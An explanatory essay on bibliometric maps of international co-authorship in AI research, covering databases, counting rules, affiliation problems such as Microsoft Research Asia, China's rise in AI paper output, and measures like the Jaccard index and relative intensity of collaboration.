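# How countries cluster in AI research co-authorship, and where China sits

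## What a co-authorship map of countries records

A scientific paper lists its authors and the institution where each one works. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, use these lists to trace who does research with whom. If a paper lists institutions in two countries, an analyst can record a tie between those countries. Many thousands of these ties make up a co-authorship network, a map in which each country is a point and the line between two countries has a weight equal to the number of papers they share. In artificial intelligence (AI), much of the interest in these maps concerns how close the United States and China are to each other and which other countries are close to either of them.

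### From addresses to ties

The *Technical Appendix* to the publication figures of the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) describes how analysts convert each author's listed institutional address into a country and count each country once per paper. An article by one author in the United States, two in France and one in Canada creates three ties, one for each pair of countries, and adds one shared paper to each. The second French author doesn't affect the result because France is counted only once.

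An international paper is one whose authors list institutions in at least two countries. The collaboration rate is the share of a country's or field's papers that are international. For AI papers from 2017 to 2022, Boothby and Schneider (2024), in *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*, put the rate at 61% for the United Kingdom, 40% for Germany, 37% for the United States, 25% for Japan, 17% for China and 10% for India. Geography accounts for some of this spread, because researchers in a large country have more potential partners at home. A joint paper by Stanford and MIT is domestic even though they are more than 4,000 kilometres apart, while one by universities in Vienna and Bratislava, about 60 kilometres apart, is international.

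The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) contains a simple co-authorship map of countries, covering AI articles from 2003 to 2022. The Board governs the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research. The map includes the 60 countries with the most articles and draws a line between two of them only if they share at least 400. Thicker lines mean more shared articles, and larger points mean more articles in total. China has 274,096 articles and the United States has 133,601. They share 13,631, more than any other pair, which is about 5% of China's total and 10% of the United States' total. Each of the ten largest pairs includes China or the United States. The United Kingdom and Germany are the largest pair that includes neither, ranking eleventh with 2,166 shared articles.

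The Board notes that the two countries' central position may result from their high output, since a country with more papers has more chances to share one. The threshold of 400 joint papers also favours large producers, because two small neighbours could write a third of their AI papers together and still fall short. Slovakia and Czechia are a very strong pair on the Board's second map, which adjusts for size, but are barely visible on the count map.

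The Board used a standard layout algorithm, which tends to place strongly linked countries close together, but the distance between two points is not an exact measure of anything. NCSES warns that in a similar map of semiconductor research, the position of a single point has no meaning on its own, and running the program again may give a slightly different picture.

### The databases

Five databases supply the data for nearly all maps of AI research. Scopus, from the publisher Elsevier, and Web of Science, from Clarivate, are subscription services whose staff and advisers select which journals and conferences to include. Microsoft Academic Graph was a free catalogue that Microsoft retired at the start of 2022. OpenAlex, an open catalogue launched to replace it, took over much of its content. Dimensions, from the company Digital Science, has free and paid versions.

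The choice of database can change the count of AI publications considerably. *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'* (Okamura, 2022) found more than 150,000 Chinese AI works for 2021 in OpenAlex, while Boothby and Schneider found 42,524 for 2022 in Scopus. Some of the difference comes from how each study defined AI, and some from the preprints, datasets and books that OpenAlex includes and Scopus mostly leaves out.

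The selection of publications also affects countries unequally. Scopus requires an English title and abstract, so it undercounts Chinese and Japanese research. NCSES then removes journals and conferences with doubtful peer review before counting. Across all fields from 2008 to 2023, this filter removed about 13% of India's articles and 7% of China's, compared with 1.5% of US articles.

### One paper, several counts

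Suppose three people write a paper, two in country X and one in country Y. Okamura uses this example to explain his choice of counting rule. The table extends the example to other rules, with the author in Y listed last.

| Rule | Credit to X | Credit to Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credit for each author | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Whole counting: one for each country | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting by author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
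| Fractional counting by country | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Last author takes all | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Okamura chose whole counting, which he calls "binary counting", because he wanted to know whether a country took part in a piece of work, regardless of team size. In his second example, ten countries contribute ten authors each to one paper. Counting every author gives each country 10 credits, fractional counting gives 0.1, and whole counting gives 1, the same as for a paper by two people.

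Under whole counting, the countries' totals add up to more than the number of papers in the world. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports this as a frequent criticism, along with the reply that whole counting measures participation while fractional counting measures contribution. The reply seems right, and it explains why NCSES can use fractional counting for a country's output and whole counting for its collaborations, while warning against comparing the two sets of figures directly. China's rank among producers can change with the counting rule. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) argues that a simple choice between full and fractional counting leaves out many methods in use.

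*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) assigns each paper to the country where its last author works, since in many laboratory sciences the last author heads the group. *Statistical relationships between corresponding authorship, international co-authorship and citation impact* (2020) instead uses the country of the corresponding author, who handles the correspondence with the journal. Both rules can be used to count how many papers each country leads, but they cannot map ties between countries because they assign each paper to only one.

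The counting rule also changes the lines on a map. Under whole counting, a paper from two countries adds one tie and a paper from ten countries adds 45, one for every possible pair. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (2016) shows how large the effect can be on a map of universities. National borders seemed to play only a minor role in collaboration under whole counting, but collaboration seemed to run strongly within them when fractional counting was used. A small number of papers, each with a very large number of universities, caused the difference.

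This problem should be smaller in AI than in particle physics. *Understanding Team Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence from the perspective of Geographic Distance* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that most AI papers come from one or two countries.

### Whose country?

A co-authorship map assigns researchers to countries by their employer's address. A Chinese citizen at a university in California is counted under the United States, and a paper they write with a compatriot in Boston is domestic. If the co-author is in Shanghai, the paper is a US–China tie, even if both authors grew up in the same city. Okamura uses the "nationality" of a work to mean the location of the institutions, not the citizenship of the researchers.

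Authors with two affiliations cause more problems, because a professor who lists one university in Beijing and another in Texas can produce a US–China paper alone. In *What is Research Collaboration?* (1997), Katz and Martin made the general point that international collaboration between institutions need not involve any collaboration between individuals.

Such appointments are common enough to matter in at least one country, Russia. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), a study of how the war in Ukraine has affected research, reports that 6,766 of the 67,383 active scholars in Russia in 2010, about one in ten across all fields, listed both a Russian and a foreign institution on a single paper. Some double affiliations reflect real work in two places, and others are honorary. A fall in their number would lower the count of shared papers even if no scientists stopped working together.

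Hong Kong and Taiwan have their own codes in the standard international list (HK and TW), so the analyst has to decide whether to keep them separate from mainland China. The National Science Board avoids ruling on their status by calling its units "regions, countries, or economies". Tang and colleagues labelled Hong Kong and Taiwan as China, so their list of the most frequent domestic partnerships for 1997–2009 includes National Taiwan University and Academia Sinica, both in Taipei, as a Chinese pair with 86 papers. A paper by a university in Shenzhen and one in Hong Kong counts as international, and raises China's collaboration rate, if the map separates the territories. Merging them makes that paper domestic and counts Hong Kong's ties with the United States as China's.

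### The Microsoft case

Microsoft has its headquarters near Seattle and a large research laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing. The laboratory lists its address as Danling Street in Haidian, the same district as Tsinghua University and Peking University. A Tsinghua student and a researcher at the laboratory who write a paper together may have needed only a short ride across the district to meet. Their paper counts as a link between China and the United States if the database records Microsoft by the location of its headquarters, but not if it uses the location of the laboratory.

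Tang and colleagues used 1.58 million AI publications from Microsoft Academic Graph, dated 1950 to 2019. They determined each affiliation's country from the latitude and longitude in the database. Their results put Microsoft 12.93 kilometres from the University of Washington, in Seattle, and about 8,715 kilometres from Tsinghua, so they located all of Microsoft in these pairs at its headquarters.

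Four of the five most frequent international partnerships they found for 2010–19 join a Chinese university to Microsoft:

| Chinese partner | Papers with Microsoft, 2010–19 |
|---|---|
| University of Science and Technology of China | 367 |
| Peking University | 242 |
| Tsinghua University | 227 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 140 |

Tang and colleagues describe these as collaborations with Microsoft in the United States, but many of them probably took place inside China. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on the text of papers from leading conferences, lists Microsoft Research Asia separately and treats it as an institute in China. For 2017 it counts 34 papers from Microsoft Research Asia and 24 from Microsoft and Microsoft Research. Under that coding, a paper by Tsinghua and Microsoft Research Asia's Beijing laboratory is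 domestic.

The rest of the 2020 list has the same problem. Princeton University and Siemens appear as a US–German pair some 6,600 kilometres apart, although Siemens had a research laboratory in Princeton. The most frequent international pair for 1950–96 is Bell Labs and Alcatel-Lucent, a company that was formed only in 2006 and then owned Bell Labs.

The distortion of a whole map is harder to estimate. The four Microsoft partnerships add up to 976 papers, or fewer if some papers involve two of the universities. That is about 7% of the 13,631 US–China articles on the NSF map, though the two figures come from different databases and periods. The NSF assigns countries by the address each author lists, so it should place the laboratory in China whenever its researchers give a Beijing address. A correction would therefore probably leave the US–China tie in place, but it might considerably change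 the ranking of the busiest partnerships within it.

There is also a case for labelling the Beijing laboratory American. An Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post reported that its researchers had written at least three papers with scholars at a Chinese military university, and treated the papers as a matter of US firms' ties with China. Ownership may be the right basis for studying the control of technology, but location is better for studying where scientists work together.

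### What the record leaves out

*Frontlines and faultlines* audited 187.6 million OpenAlex works from 2000 to 2023, in all fields, and found that 56% had no country recorded. The share was 64% in 2000, 35% in 2022 and 42% in 2023. The usual cause is a failure to match the text of an address to a known institution, since nearly nine in ten institutions in OpenAlex's registry have a country. Okamura excluded works of unknown country and assumed that they follow the same trends as the rest.

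A lot depends on that assumption. Large and well-known institutions are easier to match, so the missing works probably come more often from smaller ones. The share of works with a known country also rose from 39% in 2016 to 65% in 2022, which alone could raise a count of shared papers by about two-thirds. Ratios between counts are more reliable if the gaps are similar in the countries compared. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* tested how missing country data affected its results and judged the effect too small to matter, but it studied American innovation, not ties between pairs of countries.

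Scopus has the same fault on a smaller scale. *Red alert* (2025) counted nearly 1.9 million Scopus records that list an affiliation but no country. They make up less than 1% of records in recent years, but about 135,000 of them date from 1985 alone, so maps of earlier decades are affected more. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) still found Scopus more precise for individual institutions, and suggested that relative comparisons may give similar results in either database.

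Other research never reaches a database. Companies keep some of their AI work to themselves, and governments classify some of theirs. Conversations at conferences, shared code and advice by email also go unrecorded unless they lead to a joint paper. Ponomariov and Boardman (2016) point out in *What is co-authorship?* that a name can also appear on a paper for reasons other than collaboration. Katz and Martin called co-authorship a partial indicator, which still seems fair. It works best for comparing many papers under one rule, and is a poor measure of how much any two people worked together.

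AI tools now also inflate the number of papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where many AI researchers post their papers, had nearly doubled in two years to 40,363, partly because of such tools. In October 2026 arXiv began limiting each author to two new papers a month, but that month's total was even higher, at about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Researchers in two countries can therefore co-author more papers each year without their countries collaborating more closely.

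## China's rank among producers of AI papers

China published few AI papers before 2000 and now publishes more than any other country. Estimates of when it passed the United States range from 2005 to about 2020, and the studies with the earliest and latest dates both use the OpenAlex database. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the definition of an AI paper. China also seems to have taken the lead twice, which may explain some of the disagreement.

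### The most productive institutions

Lists of institutions give the clearest view of the early decades. *Atlas of Science Collaboration, 1971–2020* (Okamura, 2023) ranks universities and research institutes by the number of AI works they produced in each period. None of the top 50 was in China in 1971–1990 or 1991–2000. The table divides the top 30 by location for the three later periods.

| Period | Mainland China | United States | Elsewhere | First place |
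|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | 0 | 25 | 5 | University of California, Berkeley (4,734 works) |
| 2001–2010 | 9 | 14 | 7 | Tsinghua University (16,391) |
| 2011–2020 | 14 | 9 | 7 | Chinese Academy of Sciences (36,084) |

The five outsiders on the first list are Toronto, Tokyo, Cambridge, Oxford and the National University of Singapore. Mainland Chinese institutions took the first four places in the 2000s and the first five in the 2010s. Stanford published more than four times as many AI works in the 2010s as in the 1990s but fell from second place to sixth. The middle row would show ten Chinese institutions if it included Hong Kong Polytechnic University, which ranked 29th.

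These lists favour large organisations, so they are an imperfect guide to whole countries. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has institutes in many cities, and its university is listed separately. If a researcher gives both affiliations on a paper, it counts towards each. A country can also fill the top of such a list without producing the most papers if its rival's research is spread over more universities.

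### Two rises and a dip

In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, Hung (2025) calculated each country's share of the world's AI publications from OpenAlex data prepared by the OECD. Hung used fractional counting, so the countries' shares add up to 100%.

| Share of AI publications (%) | China | United States | EU (27 countries) | India | Japan | United Kingdom |
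|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.9 | 27.6 | 29.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 2005 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 2010 | 28.7 | 14.9 | 23.0 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 2015 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 23.2 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 2020 | 20.6 | 18.5 | 17.3 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 35.9 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

China's share of AI papers caught up with that of the United States in 2005–06 and was almost twice as large by 2010. The gap then narrowed until the two countries were nearly equal in 2016–17, and in 2015 the EU as a bloc had a larger share than either. China's lead grew again after 2020, and its share in 2025 was three times that of the United States. The 2025 figures are provisional because OpenAlex adds some papers late. The US share could fall even if US researchers published more papers every year, if output elsewhere grew faster.

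Using a statistical test, Hung finds a break in China's trend in 2012. He links it to the breakthrough in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and to China's national investment in the field. The dates fit this interpretation poorly, because China's share was lower in 2015 than in 2010 and the government did not publish its national AI plan until 2017. The 2012 break more likely reflects the decline in China's share than the rise that followed.

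Okamura found a similar dip in many fields in China, which peaked around 2011, fell sharply and rose sharply again from about 2016. He suggests that a loss of researchers may have caused it. According to the OECD, China had 2.11 researchers for every 1,000 employed people in 2008 and 1.52 in 2009, and UNESCO's figures show a fall of similar size. Fewer researchers in 2009 could have led to fewer papers about two years later.

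This explanation looks weak. China adopted the OECD's narrower definition of a researcher in 2009, and much of the drop probably came from that change. The number of researchers also grew over the two decades as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with a slump in papers that lasted until 2016.

Gaps in OpenAlex may have contributed to the dip. Its address data improved after 2016, which would have raised Okamura's counts even if research output had not grown. But Hung's shares, which should cancel most of this effect, still show the dip. Either Chinese researchers published a smaller share of AI papers in the middle of the decade, or OpenAlex missed more of their papers than of other researchers'. It is hard to tell which from national totals.

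### The Digital Science report

In *DeepSeek and the New Geopolitics of AI* (July 2025), Daniel Hook, the chief executive of Digital Science, used the company's Dimensions database to count AI papers from China. He found 671 in 2000 and 23,695 in 2024, a 35-fold increase. World output grew about sixfold over the same period, from just under 10,000 papers to 60,000, according to the company's summary, *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025).

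For 2024, Hook counted 10,055 papers from the EU, 6,378 from the United States and 2,747 from the United Kingdom. Their sum, 19,180, is lower than China's total. The number of distinct papers is probably lower still, since a paper by authors in London and Paris would appear in both the British and the EU count.

Hook also found that China had become the top partner in AI research for the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. According to the report, China itself needs "less reciprocal collaboration than any of them" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*, 2025).

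Some of this imbalance arises because China publishes more AI papers than its partners. A joint paper adds one to each country's total, but it is a larger share of the smaller total. By Hook's figures for 2024, US–China papers make up a share of American output 3.7 times as large as their share of Chinese output. For UK–China papers, the ratio between British and Chinese shares is 8.6. China would therefore appear less dependent on each of its partners even if researchers on both sides valued the joint work equally.

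The data also don't fully support the word "need". Shares of papers show how much of a country's output has foreign co-authors, but not what would happen to the rest of its research without them. A few joint papers could introduce methods that hundreds of domestic papers then use. Hook's finding is better evidence that China has many other papers than that it could do without its partners.

### What counts as an AI paper

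Okamura counted more than 150,000 AI papers for China alone in 2021, which is more than Hook counted for the whole world in 2024. A white paper by Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science put the world total for 2024 at 954,500, according to China Daily (2025). That is about 16 times Hook's figure.

AI research has no agreed boundary, so a paper that uses a neural network to find tumours in X-rays could count as AI, medicine or both. Hung cites Liu and colleagues (2021), who ran their own search strategy and three others on Web of Science and got sets of papers that differed substantially in size and content.

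The count also depends on which types of publication and which languages it includes. Many AI researchers publish at conferences and on preprint servers, so a count of journal articles alone would miss much of the field. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) uses a collection from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that includes Chinese-language work as well as books and theses. An automated system identifies which items concern AI.

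NCSES's *AI articles, by selected country* is stricter. It covers only peer-reviewed journals and selected conferences in Scopus, and identifies AI papers mostly by the journal's subject class, so it can easily miss an AI paper in a medical journal. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* counts an article if OpenAlex lists AI as its main topic.

| Source | Database | What counts as an AI paper | Size of the count, or China's lead |
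|---|---|---|---|
| Okamura | OpenAlex | Any work, including preprints, books and datasets, with the tag "artificial intelligence" or one of its subtopics | Over 150,000 from China in 2021; China ahead from about 2020 |
| Hung | OpenAlex, through the OECD | Publications with the tag "AI" or "machine learning" | China ahead from 2005–06, nearly level in 2016–17 |
| Poleg | OpenAlex | Articles with AI as their main topic | China's share about twice the US share in 2025 |
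| Hook's report | Dimensions | AI-related publications | 60,000 worldwide in 2024; China at 3.7 times the US total |
| NCSES | Scopus | Peer-reviewed articles in science and engineering, by the journal's subject class | China at about twice the US total for 2003–22 |
| Fudan white paper | Compiled with Nature Research Intelligence | AI journal papers, probably including many that apply AI in other sciences | 954,500 worldwide in 2024 |

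The counting rule may partly explain why Hung's and Okamura's dates for China overtaking the United States differ by about 15 years. Hung used fractional counting, which gives less credit to countries that collaborate more and so favors China over the United States. Boothby and Schneider's collaboration rates, 37% for the United States and 17% for China, allow an estimate of the effect. If every international paper involved two countries and each received half the credit, the United States would keep 81.5% of its whole count and China 91.5%, a relative gain for China of about 12%. That could shift the date by a year or two if the countries were close, but China's share in Hung's 2010 data was nearly twice that of the United States, a much larger difference than 12%.

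Most of the gap must therefore come from which works each study included, or from changes in OpenAlex between the two downloads. Poleg's result supports this. He uses whole counting and finds that China's share was twice the US share in 2025, compared with three times in Hung's data. The counting rule would account for only about a third of that difference.

Times Higher Education used Scopus data to count about 41,000 AI papers from China between 2011 and 2015 and almost 25,500 from the United States, followed by Japan with 11,700 and the United Kingdom with 10,100. By that count, China was well ahead of the United States years before the date Okamura gives for China overtaking it.

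According to Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), the Fudan white paper gives a later date, 2018, for when China first led the world. But the white paper compares countries only from 2015 onwards, so it couldn't show a lead that China gained and lost before then. The best reading is probably that China passed the United States in the second half of the 2000s, fell back in the mid-2010s, at least in some databases, and retook the lead between about 2017 and 2020. That would reconcile all of these dates, though Okamura doesn't mention an earlier crossing. Either way, every count of recent papers puts China first.

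### Citations and notable models

China published more AI papers than any other country in 2011–2015, but a typical one attracted comparatively little attention. Times Higher Education ranked China only 34th for papers from those years by field-weighted citation impact, which compares the citations a paper receives with the average for its subject and year.

The gap has since narrowed. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracks the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. China's number rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the United States' fell from 64 to 46, according to *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), Fudan University's summary of the 2026 edition. China was well ahead in total citations, with 20.6% of the world's against 12.6% for the United States, as The Next Web (2026) reported from the same edition.

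| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers in Dimensions, 2024 | 23,695 | 6,378 |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2026 AI Index | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Entries in the 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 35 | 59 |

China's advantage shrinks down the table and becomes a deficit. Total citations depend partly on the number of papers. Hook estimates that China receives more than 40% of citation attention, close to its share of papers in his data, which suggests that Chinese papers have roughly average influence. The list of 100 depends much less on volume, but it is so short that a handful of papers could change the order.

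Hung makes a stronger claim for China, estimating that it produced about 48% of high-impact AI publications in 2025, a larger share than its share of all publications, and that its citations per paper passed those of the United States in 2018–19. These results should be treated with caution. His average for US papers falls from about 70 citations for 2000 to about 15 for 2025, but a fall is expected even if nothing else changes, because older papers have had far longer to collect citations. His average for Chinese papers rises to about 38 for 2025, which is implausible for papers that were at most about a year old when he analysed them. He also writes that the United States had the highest impact per paper throughout the period, which contradicts his claim that China passed it in 2018–19.

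The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state institute, is more modest about the country's position. Its 2026 index scores 46 countries on AI innovation and gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reported that an official at the institute said China still trails in areas including the number of highly cited papers at leading AI conferences. The institute has little reason to understate China's achievements, and many of the most influential AI papers appear at leading conferences.

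Topic choice may also affect citations. Mainland Chinese research is the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covers a wider range, according to a report for the first quarter of 2026 described in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). Papers on popular topics have more readers who might cite them, so China's citation share could rise without its papers becoming better than others on the same subject.

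Notable models are the AI systems that the Index's compilers judge most important. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 from the United States and 35 from China in 2025, while Fudan's summary from April 2026 gives 50 and 30. The American lead is about the same in both. It was much larger in 2023, at 61 to 15.

A country's rank by AI papers can differ from its rank by notable models because different institutions produce them. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, whereas universities and public institutes still write most of China's AI papers. Hung suggests that the American share of papers has fallen partly because leading researchers have moved to companies whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If so, paper counts increasingly understate American research.

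The Nature Index, which tracks papers in selected journals, is less useful here. Research Information's *China extends lead in Nature Index global research rankings* reports that China's output in the 2026 edition rose by 22.4% in a year, but that figure is for all the sciences the index covers, not AI.

### Why so few of China's papers are international

China produces many AI papers but has a low rate of international collaboration. Okamura found that about 40% of US works in AI involved international collaboration in 2021, a lower share than in the leading European countries. The shares for China and India were notably lower still. Boothby and Schneider found the same order for 2017–2022.

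Okamura offers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. Having many researchers may reduce the need for foreign partners, or research institutions' policies may keep more work within the country.

The size of China's research community must explain some of the difference. Hook estimates that China has 30,000 active AI researchers, the EU 20,000 and the United States 10,000, according to Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off*. Ellis adds that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, which gives a specialist many possible partners at home.

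India is a problem for this explanation. Its share of AI publications in 2020 was less than half that of the United States, by Hung's count, but its collaboration rate is about a quarter of the American rate. If size were the main cause, India's rate should be higher than the United States'. Something else must limit Indian researchers' international collaboration, and it could affect China too. Travel funding, language and the number of researchers with foreign training are plausible causes, though none is quite what Okamura means by policy.

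Policy probably matters for some Chinese institutions. Of the 14 mainland institutions in the Atlas's top 30 for 2011–2020, one, the National University of Defense Technology, belongs to the armed forces, and four have long-standing ties to the defence industry: Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University. Secrecy rules in China and caution abroad may limit their foreign partnerships. These five produced more than 93,000 AI works in the decade, enough for a low collaboration rate among them to lower the national figure. Comparing their rates with those of civilian universities of similar size would help separate the two explanations.

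## How the distance between two countries is measured

The National Science Board noted of its map that countries with more papers have more chances to share one. Van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *How to Normalize Co-Occurrence Data*, call this the size effect and distinguish it from the similarity effect, which comes from a real affinity between the partners. The number of articles that the United States and China share reflects both effects, so it alone can't show whether their tie is closer than one between two small countries. Analysts therefore divide the number of shared papers by some measure of the countries' sizes. They use several such measures, which can rank the same ties differently.

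The size effect also matters when a country's share of research shrinks. *The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science* (Sivertsen, Zhang and colleagues) examines Russian research around the time of the war in Ukraine. Russia's share of the world's articles fell clearly, but the share of Russian articles with foreign co-authors fell only slightly. A count of joint papers would have combined the two declines and made Russia look more isolated than it was.

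### Affinity and co-authorship distance

Okamura defines the affinity of two countries as the papers they share divided by the papers that involve at least one of them:

A = n(XY) / (n(X) + n(Y) − n(XY))

Here n(X) and n(Y) are the two countries' paper totals, and n(XY) is the number of papers they share. Subtracting n(XY) avoids counting shared papers twice. Statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard index, after the botanist Paul Jaccard.

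The co-authorship distance between two countries is D = 1 − A, where A is their affinity. It is 0 if they share every paper and 1 if they share none. The United States and China share more AI articles than any other pair of countries. By the Board's counts, their affinity is 13,631 / 394,066, or about 0.035, so their distance is 0.965, which is still close to the maximum.

Three invented ties show how affinity treats size.

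| Tie | Papers from X | Papers from Y | Shared | Affinity | Share of X's papers | Share of Y's papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large countries | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.053 | 10% | 10% |
| A large and a small country | 100,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 0.053 | 6% | 30% |
| Two small countries | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.053 | 10% | 10% |

All three have the same affinity, 1/19. But the small country writes 30% of its papers with its partner in the second row and only 10% in the third. Affinity gives one number for both sides of a tie, so it can't show that the tie matters more to one of them. Okamura acknowledges that his measure is symmetric and suggests adding one that treats researchers' moves from X to Y separately from moves from Y to X.

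Affinity also can't exceed the smaller country's total papers divided by the larger's. If a country with 1,000 papers shares all of them with a country that has 100,000, their affinity is only 0.01 and their distance is 0.99, which is greater than the distance between the United States and China. This limit hardly affects the United States and China, for which it is about 0.49, but it prevents a very small country from ever looking close to either.

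A country's growth can also change its affinity with another country. Suppose China had published only 10,000 AI articles, had still written 5% of them with American co-authors, and the US total had been the same as on the Board's map. The affinity would be about 0.0035, a tenth of the actual value. The joint articles would still be 5% of China's total, but only 0.4% of the US total instead of 10%. Some of the long rise in US–China affinity could therefore come from China's growth alone.

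Affinity cancels any growth that two countries have in common. If both totals and the number of shared papers double, the ratio stays the same. This makes affinity better than a raw count for comparing decades, which is one of Okamura's main uses for it.

### The triangle inequality

Okamura wanted a measure that behaves like an ordinary distance. In particular, he required the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct route:

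D(X,Z) ≤ D(X,Y) + D(Y,Z)

His reason was that if X is close to Y, and Y is close to Z, then X and Z should also be close. This may not hold for raw counts, since X and Z may share few papers even if both share many with Y.

The Jaccard distance does satisfy the inequality. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, gives two short proofs, one of which works with an equivalent statement about affinities:

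A(X,Y) + A(Y,Z) ≤ 1 + A(X,Z)

If the two affinities on the left are both 0.8, X and Z must have an affinity of at least 0.6. But if they are both 0.05, the left side is only 0.1 and the right side is at least 1, so the inequality holds even if X and Z share no papers. It limits the affinity between X and Z only if the other two affinities add up to more than 1, and for large AI producers they add up to far less.

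In practice, Okamura's objection to raw counts also applies to affinity. China can be relatively close to the United States, and the United States to Britain, without this affecting how close China is to Britain. The mathematical properties of the distance are still useful because Okamura groups countries with Ward's method, which treats them as points in space.

### Rival measures

The best-known alternative is Salton's cosine, named after the computer scientist Gerard Salton. It divides the shared papers by the geometric mean of the two totals:

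Cosine = n(XY) / √(n(X) × n(Y))

According to *On the Normalization and Visualization of Author Co-Citation Data* (2009), many studies have compared the cosine with the Jaccard index without settling which is better. The two often rank pairs in the same order.

The probabilistic affinity index takes a different approach and compares the number of shared papers with the number to expect by chance. If N is the total number of papers in the world, country X appears on a fraction n(X)/N of them and country Y on a fraction n(Y)/N. If the two appeared independently of each other, they would share n(X) × n(Y) / N papers. The index is the actual number divided by this expected number:

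Index = N × n(XY) / (n(X) × n(Y))

A value of 1 means that two countries share as many papers as chance predicts, and a value of 2 means twice as many. This chance baseline is similar to the null models that other researchers build by randomising a whole network, but simpler.

Sivertsen and colleagues promote a third measure, the Relative Intensity of Collaboration (RIC). It divides Y's share of X's papers by Y's share of everyone else's:

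RIC = [n(XY) / n(X)] / [(n(Y) − n(XY)) / (N − n(X))]

Sivertsen and colleagues plot this measure beside the number of joint articles for the United States and for China in 2022, which helps separate the partners each country favours from those that simply publish a lot.

The next table applies these measures to the three invented ties, in a world with a million papers.

| Tie | Affinity | Cosine | Probabilistic index | RIC |
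|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large countries | 0.053 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A large and a small country | 0.053 | 0.134 | 3.0 | 3.9 for the large country, 3.1 for the small one |
| Two small countries | 0.053 | 0.100 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The cosine ranks the unequal pair first, while the probabilistic index and RIC rank the two small countries first. By chance alone, the two large countries would share 10,000 papers, which is the number they do share. The two small countries would share 400 by chance, but they share 2,000.

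Van Eck and Waltman argue that the Jaccard index and the cosine are both unsuitable for removing the size effect. They hold that if a country's output and its shared papers with every partner all double, its similarity to those partners should stay the same. The probabilistic index has this property and the other two don't. They also prove that no measure with this property can meet the basic requirements for comparing two sets, which the Jaccard index does meet. An analyst therefore has to choose whether to measure how much two countries' research overlaps or how strongly they favour each other.

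RIC has one technical advantage over the probabilistic index, which can fall when two countries collaborate more. Suppose two countries each have 100 papers, 90 of them joint, out of 1,000 papers worldwide. The index is 9. If they then write another 100 papers together, it falls to 5.2, while RIC rises from 81 to 85.5. In *Validity and bias of indicators of international collaboration*, Smolinsky and Yang (2024) recommend RIC partly because it avoids this kind of flaw. They also recommend a symmetric alternative based on odds ratios. The flaw should matter little for large AI producers, because it appears only if joint papers make up at least half of the smaller country's total.

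### Which papers to count

The choice of papers can matter more than the choice of formula. In *How to calculate the relative intensity of collaboration (RIC) for countries*, Fuchs and Rousseau worked through an example with psychology articles from 2020 in Web of Science. Of 61,877 articles worldwide, Japan had 995, the United States had 26,974, and the two shared 171. Fuchs and Rousseau calculated RIC both from international articles and from the links between countries on those articles. Their counts can also be used to calculate the other measures in the table.

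| Measure | What it counts | Japan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity | All articles | 0.006 |
| Cosine | All articles | 0.033 |
| Probabilistic index | All articles | 0.39 |
| RIC, from Japan's side | All articles | 0.39 |
| Probabilistic index | International articles | 0.96 |
| RIC, from Japan's side | International articles | 0.96 |
| RIC, from Japan's side | Links between countries | 0.60 |

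The probabilistic index and RIC give almost the same result when calculated from the same articles. But the tie between Japan and the United States looks less than half as strong as expected when all articles are counted, and about as strong as expected when only international ones are. The first calculation treats Japan's 601 purely domestic articles as missed chances to work with Americans. The second includes only articles that Japanese researchers wrote with a foreign partner.

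The United States appears on 43% of Japan's international articles but accounts for only 15% of Japan's links. The share of links is lower because many of those articles involve several countries.

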